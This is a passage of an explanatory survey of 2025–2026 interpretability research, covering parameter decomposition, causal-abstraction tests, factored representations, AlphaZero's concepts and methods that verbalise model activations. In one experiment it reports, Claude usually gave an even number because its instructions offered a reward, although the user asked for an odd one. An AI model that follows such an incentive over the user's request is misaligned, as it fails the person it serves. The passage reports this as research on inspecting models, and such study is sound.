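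Another pair is more concentrated, with most of its effect in head 3 and some in head 5. Its query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and its key part responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Linguists distinguish the "it" in "it is raining", which refers to nothing, from the "it" in "it is mine". The pair responds to both, so for this detector the distinction is largely an assumed split, although the key part tends to matter more when "it" refers to nothing. The pair also sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

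### Editing the weights by hand

If the parts are real units of computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in the third layer that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked and mostly did not affect other uses of the colon, whereas a rule applied to every colon would have changed those too.

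The researchers compared their edit with LoRA, a conventional training method that learns a small correction to a weight matrix. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they picked emoticons because the model had a few parts devoted to them. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when it limited training to a single part whose description mentioned only German.

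Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a stricter test on a 12-layer model that had learned the common Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They picked two pairs of parts that seemed specific to these lines and swapped the writing directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The decomposition had not been trained to allow such swaps, and they tried no other pairs, so the result is good evidence that the parts capture how the model stores these endings. However, short memorised phrases are an easy case.

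### Cost and the need for separable mechanisms

The exchange was possible in a larger model because Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the weights involved in chosen inputs. Their method collects all the other weights in one large remainder, which stays active for ordinary text. When they left out the remainder and the ordinary text, the parts still reproduced the chosen phrases, but removing any part badly disrupted other text. This is a reason to be cautious about decompositions based on a couple of sentences, such as the earlier one of GPT-2 Small.

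They also returned to the four-layer model and decomposed its handling of CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, although a person would probably describe both as indentation. This shows that the model has some language-specific parts for indentation, but it may also have a general one, because the researchers had selected parts that were active mainly on CSS.

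Even the 12-layer model is tiny by current standards, with 85 million weights outside its token vectors. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that fully decomposing the most advanced models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. They also warn that if a network has several mechanisms for the same task, the method may find only some of them, because those are enough to reproduce the output.

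According to Goodfire's *VPD explainer*, researchers who find parts that meet all four conditions can be confident that they have found real computational structure. For the language model, the conditions hold only approximately, and Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious. They have no general measure of how simple a part is and regard their penalties as stand-ins for one. Their maps of how parts influence each other show where information flows on a given prompt, but not the full calculation at each step.

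The method also assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader objected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found the previous-token parts, which the model uses almost everywhere. The researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token, and could not separate circuits that are always active together. The researchers also note that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms presupposes that such mechanisms exist, which is disputed.

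## 2025–2026: whether a network has one correct decomposition

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers tested whether a network has a single set of true parts by counting how many explanations of a small network passed the usual tests. Far too many passed to single out one as correct. Others generated training data from known hidden parts and checked whether networks represented those parts separately. The networks in these experiments came close to a precise prediction.

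### Swapping values between two runs

Much of this work uses interchange interventions, a form of patching in which researchers use a proposed algorithm to predict the effect of each patch. Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and must answer "yes" if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm compares the letters within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

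| Run | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: AA, BC | Same | Different | No |
| Source input: DE, FF | Different | Same | No |
| Base input, with the first comparison taken from the source | Different | Different | Yes |

To make the same swap in the network, a researcher has to guess which part of the activation stores the first comparison. The researcher copies that part from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. If the algorithm describes the network, the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

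The comparison may not correspond to any particular group of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activation to new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards. They usually train the map to make the swaps succeed. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if all the swaps work under some permitted map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained on a task like the one above. Researchers could not match its neurons directly to the two comparisons, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal both.

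### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". An explanation has to specify both the steps and the neurons that perform them.

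The team first looked for sub-networks that still computed XOR with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then counted the ways to label each sub-network's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per sub-network, or 45,543 in total. Next they took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every interchange intervention succeeded. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

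The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks.

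These counts depend on the tests. A sub-network passes if it works alone, even if it would fail once some of the deleted neurons were restored. Adversarial parameter decomposition penalises this failure, so a stricter test might reject many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring simpler explanations, as measured by sparsity, did not single one out. Their networks were tiny and computed very simple functions. They accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

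### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, possibly an infinite one, as all texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
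3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions show the source of the problem. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can use the activation to identify the input and calculate what the algorithm would compute for it. After the swap, the map can select an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the selected activation into an output.

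The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible nonlinear maps on Pythia models of several sizes. In the task, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but the maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Untrained models have random weights, so a perfect match can't mean that they have learned the algorithm.

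Linear maps were more discriminating. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only by the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. In the network that compares pairs, the comparisons could be found in every layer with nonlinear maps but became hard to find in the third layer with linear ones, so a claim about where a network stores something can depend on the map.

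This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers can make the test informative again by allowing only linear maps, but then they must assume that networks store information linearly. If they avoid that assumption by allowing every map, the test becomes trivial. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a map between these extremes.

### Asking whether the match generalises

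One remedy is to test the map on new cases. In an additional experiment on the recipient task, the learned map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. It had apparently fit particular names instead of a general procedure.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had used similar arguments decades earlier against loose definitions of what it means for a physical object to run a program. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. If a child solves the pairs task by comparing the items in each pair, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows pointing up or down. We can't make that kind of prediction from a map that works only for the cases used to build it.

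They also cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how a model handles variations on a task, such as the same price comparison in another currency. This gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps over others without assuming linearity in advance, though more than one explanation may still generalise.

### A carry that the model does not use

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one direction in a model distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction changes the output, a map can join the two, so that the swap seems to reveal a single variable.

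In a simplified version of their arithmetic example, part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first, c, is 1 if adding the ones digits produces a carry and −1 otherwise, but the model never uses it. The second, t, is normally 0, and the model adds it to the answer. The map keeps c and replaces t with u = t + 5c.

For 27 + 64, c is 1 and u is 5. For 18 + 11, c is −1 and u is −5. Copying u from the second sum into the first and converting back gives

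t = u − 5c = −5 − 5 = −10

The answer therefore falls from 91 to 81, just as it would if someone left out the carry. The opposite swap raises 29 to 39, and swapping between two sums that both have a carry doesn't change the answer. Every interchange intervention succeeds even though the model doesn't use c. If the map used 3.5c instead of 5c, the same swap would change the answer by 7, which doesn't match the effect of a carry.

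An earlier search with rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. *Parasite Features* found one by adding a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates. But in those coordinates, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. The two directions lined up when the paper repeated the analysis on a feature that a model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Removing both carry coordinates reduced Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and the paper also used the carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten.

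The small drop in accuracy would be weak evidence by itself, because models can sometimes compensate for an ablation, but together with the other results it makes a strong case that this carry variable is spurious. That conclusion also fits the accounts of addition that have no carry step, although Llama could still represent a carry elsewhere. The paper proves that linear maps can create such spurious variables under fairly general conditions, and rotations under stricter ones.

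### Whole blocks as the stable units

Parts of a decomposition may still be unique if researchers allow a single part to span several directions. For example, the circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and rotating the plane's two coordinate axes doesn't change the circle, so the choice of axes is arbitrary even though the plane is fixed.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a general version of this point for concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. If two representations differ only in the coordinates within each block, or in how the coordinates are ordered, every causal explanation that assigns one concept to each block carries over between them. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such explanation. This supports intervening on complete blocks rather than on single coordinates within them. But the proof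 starts from a given set of blocks, so it cannot show that a language model has only one such set.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, approached the question by building training data from five random processes run side by side. At each step, three of the processes emitted one of three symbols and the other two emitted one of four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, each with its own token. A transformer learned to predict the next token, but nothing about a token such as number 347 showed that it stood for five separate symbols.

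To predict well, the transformer has to estimate the hidden state of each process. Three of the processes have three possible states, so an estimate consists of three probabilities. These add up to 1, which means that two of them determine the third. The other two processes use a more general kind of state, but it also takes two numbers to describe. The transformer could represent these estimates in two ways:

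- **Separately.** Each of the five processes needs 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions, so together they need 5 × 2 = 10.
- **Jointly.** There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, each with its own probability. These also add up to 1, which leaves 243 − 1 = 242 dimensions.

The separate, or factored, representation loses no information if the processes stay independent once the tokens are known, because the probability of any combination is then the product of five separate probabilities.

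Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. By the same measure, the factored representation would need 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. The main transformer's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but transformers with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the team varied one process at a time, the dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, and all five together took up 12, so they shared few dimensions.

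The number of dimensions and the shape of the activations matched the theory's predictions, which is much better evidence for real structure than an explanation found afterwards. The transformers also learned factored representations when each process depended on the ones before it, as long as the tokens accounted for that dependence.

### Separating what the data connect

A transformer might factor its representation only because the data allow it to do so without making its predictions less accurate. Shai and colleagues tested this by replacing some tokens with random ones, without marking which. The five processes still ran independently, but the best estimates of their states were no longer independent.

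An example with two switches shows why. Each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down. Half of all tokens report both positions correctly, and the other half are random. After the token "up, up", the probability that both switches are up is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. Each of the other three combinations has probability 1/8, so each switch taken alone is up with probability 3/4. Multiplying these separate probabilities gives 0.5625, which is too low because it ignores the fact that a token is either right about both switches or gives no information about either.

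Even so, at every noise level the transformers settled near ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they later expanded into additional dimensions and predicted more accurately. For a time, they represented the processes as independent even though this made their predictions worse.

A researcher who found the best way to divide the data would therefore have described some of these transformers incorrectly. The right description also changed during training. However, the team counted dimensions by how much the activations varied along them, so they could have missed information about the connections carried in directions that vary very little. The early representations may therefore not have been completely factored.

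The findings bear on the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network can produce good outputs while its internal representations are disordered. Shai and colleagues present their results as a reason for optimism. But they trained on data with cleanly defined parts, so their experiments show that ordinary training can produce an orderly representation, not that it usually does. Accurate predictions would not show whether a network had learned separate representations of the parts or a joint one, since both could give the same outputs.

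### Agents that respond to each other

In those experiments, any influence between two processes ran in only one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to simulated agents that respond to one another. In one experiment, the agents played a version of the game "telephone", in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Each agent had three memory states and three possible actions, giving nine combinations. A factored representation of N agents needs 8N dimensions, while a joint one needs 9^N − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions compared with 59,048.

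With three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations was within one of the number predicted for a factored representation. By the same measure, a joint representation would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions respectively, between 2.5 and 11 times as many.

The team also checked whether a transformer used these representations. In a system of two agents, they replaced the activations that represented one agent with activations from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the ideal predictions for the altered state. The replacement did not work for every process they tried. Where it did, it is stronger evidence than a count of dimensions, because it changed the estimate for one agent and left the estimate for the other in place.

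A proof by Ehrlich and colleagues also makes it harder to speak of one correct set of parts. It shows that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. The existence of such a description is therefore not evidence of anything special about the data, although some descriptions need far fewer dimensions than others. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which description a transformer will favour when several are available.

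The second is that the division depends on the transformer's input. In another pair of agents, the best estimates needed 8 dimensions when the transformer received both agents' actions and about 22 when the researchers hid one agent's. The trained transformers needed 16 and 27 on average, and the number was higher with hidden actions in all ten comparisons. The agents were the same in both cases, but they could be tracked separately only when both agents' actions were visible.

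### Whether different learners find the same categories

If some categories exist independently of human goals, different networks might arrive at the same ones. Philosophers call such categories natural kinds, and Freiesleben gives the chemical elements as a standard example. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, from AI alignment research, many different learners will form much the same high-level concepts. If that is right, a network's categories should often be ones that people already have or could learn.

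Huh and colleagues made a related claim about trained models, the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Xeno-Interpretability*, it proposes that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size. The evidence for global similarity between representations became much weaker, but similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues call the claim of local similarity the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

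Two models could both place trout close to salmon and hammer close to chisel, yet arrange animals and tools differently. Such local agreement suggests that models share many small groupings, but they could still divide the same domain into different broad categories. Researchers usually define terms such as harmfulness at that broader level.

Comparing the units found in two models does not settle whether a model's categories are human ones. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models may share a distinction that people do not make. When researchers fail to find the same units in both models, the method may be the cause, since sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds yield different units even for a single model.

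### The case for several decompositions

Pluralists hold that several decompositions of a network can be acceptable if they help people predict or control it. In science, explanations of the same thing often coexist because they serve different purposes or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe motion in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions.

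Geiger and colleagues support part of this case. They argue that a good explanation depends on its users' goals and background knowledge, and that the appropriate alignment maps may differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. The studies of addition partly fit this view, because they described the computation at different levels.

But pluralism about different questions does not explain why one question has so many answers. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of explanation fixed and still found thousands of conflicting accounts of one network. If two accounts place the same step in different neurons, they can't both be right about what those neurons do. A pluralist can reply that any account that predicts the outputs is good enough, but this is harder to accept when someone wants to edit the network or train it further. Accounts that agree on every output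 so far may predict different results after such changes, and testing those predictions can rule some of them out. For the networks that combine card shuffles, a stricter test separated two accounts that had both seemed to work.

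## 2025–2026: putting a model's concepts into words

Even if researchers agreed on the units of a network, they would still have to work out what each unit means. A unit is harder to explain when it doesn't match a familiar concept, because a name isn't enough. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to explain such units using worked examples, invented words and models trained to describe activations in English.

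### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts because people have recorded their knowledge of it for centuries, and programs now play much better than people do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts still emerged inside it during training.

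Human concepts may not cover everything such networks use. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess-playing transformer with 270 million weights. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may rely on other concepts, or may hold the familiar ones in a form harder to detect.

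Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players do not. They had no labels for such concepts, so they relied on the program's own preferences. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and rates some above others. If it prefers one continuation because of some concept, that concept should be more present along the preferred continuation than along an inferior one. (For a plan that avoids a danger, it should be less present.)

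The method therefore looks for a direction along which the preferred continuation scores higher at every step, favouring directions with few non-zero entries. For example, suppose the activation is (4, 1, 2) on the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 3) on the inferior one. The direction (1, 0, 0) separates them using only the first number, with scores of 4 and 1. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred continuation with several inferior ones that branched off at different moves, which reduced the chance of finding a meaningless direction.

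They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They showed positions that exemplify the concept to another AI agent that did not know it. They kept the concept if the agent then improved faster at playing such positions.
- **Novelty.** They compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on games between human players. They kept the concept if it contained information found only in AlphaZero's games.

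There was some evidence that AlphaZero had novel concepts. In two late layers, its activations varied along more independent directions for its own games than for grandmasters' games. The board positions in its own games varied along fewer directions than those in grandmasters' games, so a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference. But the novelty filter compares recorded games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play could also pass it.

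In one position, White has a promising attack on Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

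The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, chose moves in positions based on the concepts before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. Afterwards they found AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only four players, a before-and-after comparison can't fully distinguish learning a concept from learning that the puzzles reward surprising moves. The teachability filter also removed concepts that were hard to teach, so the result does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The remaining concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break traditional principles, which probably made it possible for grandmasters to learn them.

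### New words for a model's concepts

World chess champions are unusually good at seeing what a set of positions has in common. For other subjects, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines.

One of their reasons is that familiar names encourage false confidence. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the network's category matches ours. A new word, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", would remind researchers that the two probably differ in ways nobody has yet identified.

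A good word also has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies so widely that a listener learns almost nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a complete account of a network's circuits is too specific, and that a list of its inputs and outputs is too general.

To test the idea, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained an embedding for each word on data that marked some replies as preferable to others, and left the model's weights unchanged. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model: one set the length of a reply, and the other made repeated replies more varied. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good reply, which people could study by using the word in a prompt and examining the output.

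The first two words show that a trained vector can work in an ordinary sentence, but they stand for length and variety, which people already understood. The third is closer to the original aim because it lets people refer to the model's standard of quality, though they still have to work out from examples what that standard is, much as the grandmasters did. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it.

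They also answer the objection that existing language is enough because people can always describe a new concept in more words. They concede that any concept may be describable but argue that a long description is too cumbersome to use. If English had no word for "house", people could still describe one each time, but they would struggle to form ideas such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Some researchers expect models' concepts to converge on human ones as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect the two to diverge further once systems outperform people, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what those systems do. Their main examples come from chess and Go. But a system could also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster or more accurately, so superior performance alone doesn't show that it has new ones.

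### Noticing that a concept is missing

People have to notice a gap in their list of concepts before they can coin a word to fill it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a test for one kind of gap.

They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a diver who descends gets closer to both. The navigator doesn't track depth, and without it the two distances seem to behave inconsistently.

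In the test, each pair of concepts gets a plus sign if the two tend to rise and fall together, or a minus sign if they tend to move in opposite directions. Three concepts are "frustrated" if the product of their three pairwise signs is negative.

| Pair | Relation |
|---|---|
| Distance from North Pole and distance from South Pole | − |
| Distance from North Pole and depth | − |
| Distance from South Pole and depth | − |
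| Product of the three signs | − |

Depth has the same relation to both distances, so someone who looked only at those two relations would expect the distances to rise and fall together. All three relations can hold at once, but they conflict with what the navigator expected.

To apply the test to a network's activations, Parisini and colleagues train a model that must make its predictions through a list of human concepts, which gives a direction for each concept. They also train a sparse autoencoder, which gives unlabelled directions, and look for one that forms a frustrated trio with two concepts on the list. When they compare directions, they give more weight to differences that would change a separate classifier's predictions. In simulations of a flat and a round Earth, this weighted comparison detected greater frustration on the round one, while an ordinary comparison of angles did not.

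The researchers also tried the method on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but intensity rose with both. Frustration between positive and negative sentiment was higher when the researchers left intensity off the list. An experiment with photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result.

Both differences barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0488), and the researchers already knew which concept they had left out. In a real search, the test could find a direction that conflicts with the list, but people would still have to interpret it. The test can also miss useful concepts that cause no conflict. In the flat-Earth simulation, depth helped determine whether a location was within a given distance, but no frustration was expected because depth was unrelated to the other two concepts.

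### Describing activations in English

A more direct approach is to train a model to say what an activation contains. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a method for this in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the numerical list in the middle of an ordinary autoencoder with a passage of text. The method works as follows:

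1. Researchers record an activation from the model they are studying, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

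The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the system's error is 0.3, the system explains 70% of the variance.

The verbaliser needs preparation before the main training, because it has never received an activation from a late layer as input and at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read many pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each one stopped. They then trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these guesses. After this preparation, the two models explained about 30% to 40% of the variance, which rose to between 60% and 80% after the main training.

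The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers tested them on questions for which they knew what information an activation was likely to hold, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

They also checked whether the descriptions matched something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it ended the second with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. This changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts, usually to "mouse" or "house".

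That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention any particular number.

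Many claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

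These checks cover only claims about the input text, because nobody has a correct account of what a model is thinking to compare the descriptions with. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the studied model never worked out. Some of the information in an activation may also be impossible to put into words. A description of one activation does not show how the model arranges or combines its concepts. It might mention Tuesday without showing that the model arranges the days of the week in a circle.

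The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser then generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method to audit its models before release.

### False descriptions that still work

The main training never checks whether descriptions are true, so the accuracy of descriptions might depend on the guesses used to prepare the system. Researchers tested this in a follow-up experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They trained one system normally, and for another they told Claude to make false statements about each text.

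| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before the main training | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after the main training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged it true of the text. By the end, the two systems rebuilt activations almost equally well, but the normal one made about ten times as many plausible claims. The main training made the normal system's claims less plausible.

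Good reconstruction shows that the text distinguishes between activations, but not that the words have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbaliser describes every recipe as a text about dogs, and every text about dogs as a tax form. The reconstructor can learn to turn "dogs" into the activation for a recipe and "tax form" into the activation for dogs. Every description is false, but no information is lost. In general, anyone could swap the descriptions by a fixed rule and have the reconstructor reverse it first, without changing the reconstruction error.

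Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out the code in the example. A French description of dogs is still about dogs, so the reconstructor could still turn it into a recipe.

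In practice, the false descriptions were not a complete code of this kind, because Claude usually quoted the last word or fragment of the text correctly even when it had to make false statements. That part matters most for reconstruction. A system prepared using only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which covers the end of the text, still explained 67% of the variance. The false claims also tended to stay close to the text's theme, which may have helped the reconstructor.

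The main training did remove some kinds of error. In another test, each of Claude's guesses ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser copied the sentence at first but dropped it completely within the first 12% of the main training. Because the sentence never changed, it took up space without helping to distinguish activations. A false claim that varies with the text can help distinguish them, so training is less likely to remove it.

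The experiment used one small, fairly old model, few training documents and deliberately bad guesses. Claims from the system for Claude Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, even though that system explained only 61% of the variance. Larger systems may therefore be more reliable, but the fraction of variance explained cannot show this.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced another method, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later, and does not require training a second model to write descriptions.

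A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers calculated how small changes to an activation at one layer affect the final layer at the same and later positions in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, then applied the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that depends on the context. If a small push along some direction changes the score for "lemon" by 3, 1 and 2 in three prompts, the average is 2, and the lens associates the direction with "lemon". If the changes are 3, −3 and 0, the average is zero and the lens does not, even though the direction has a large effect in two of the prompts.

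The lens can reveal steps that the model doesn't write down. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

To estimate how much of an activation is ready for verbal report, the researchers approximated activations by adding together a small number of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. These sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. The researchers also tried this on directions for particular concepts, which they found by asking the model to talk about each one. The word directions typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of a concept's direction.

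That small part had most of the influence on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the same category and checked whether the new item became one of the five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 88% |
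| The part of each concept's direction that the lens can express | 59% |
| The rest of each concept's direction | 5% |

All the changes were the same size, so size does not explain why changing the rest of the direction had little effect. When the researchers also held the lens's readings for the two words fixed, that remaining effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the model reports concepts mainly through the part of the direction that the lens detects.

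The percentages measure variation in the activations, and one concept can account for much more variation than another, so they don't show that more than 90% of a model's concepts are impossible to put into words. The percentages also depend on the limit of about 25 words. A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so with no limit, combinations of word directions might be able to reproduce any activation.

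The lens leaves out some familiar concepts. When the model continued a story set in the past, it chose the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the story took place. The model used the distinction both times, but made the word available only when the question required it.

The lens also reads one token at a time, so it can detect "black" but not "black hole" as a single concept. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have the model suggest phrases that begin with a detected token, then compare each phrase's representation with the activation. In 2,400 questions that required an unstated intermediate concept, the right phrase was among the top ten readings 36.6% of the time, averaged over five models. A related lens raised this to 54.5%. An earlier method that uses a fixed list of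 concepts reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time, so most failures occurred because the model had not suggested that phrase.

### Distinctions with no human counterpart

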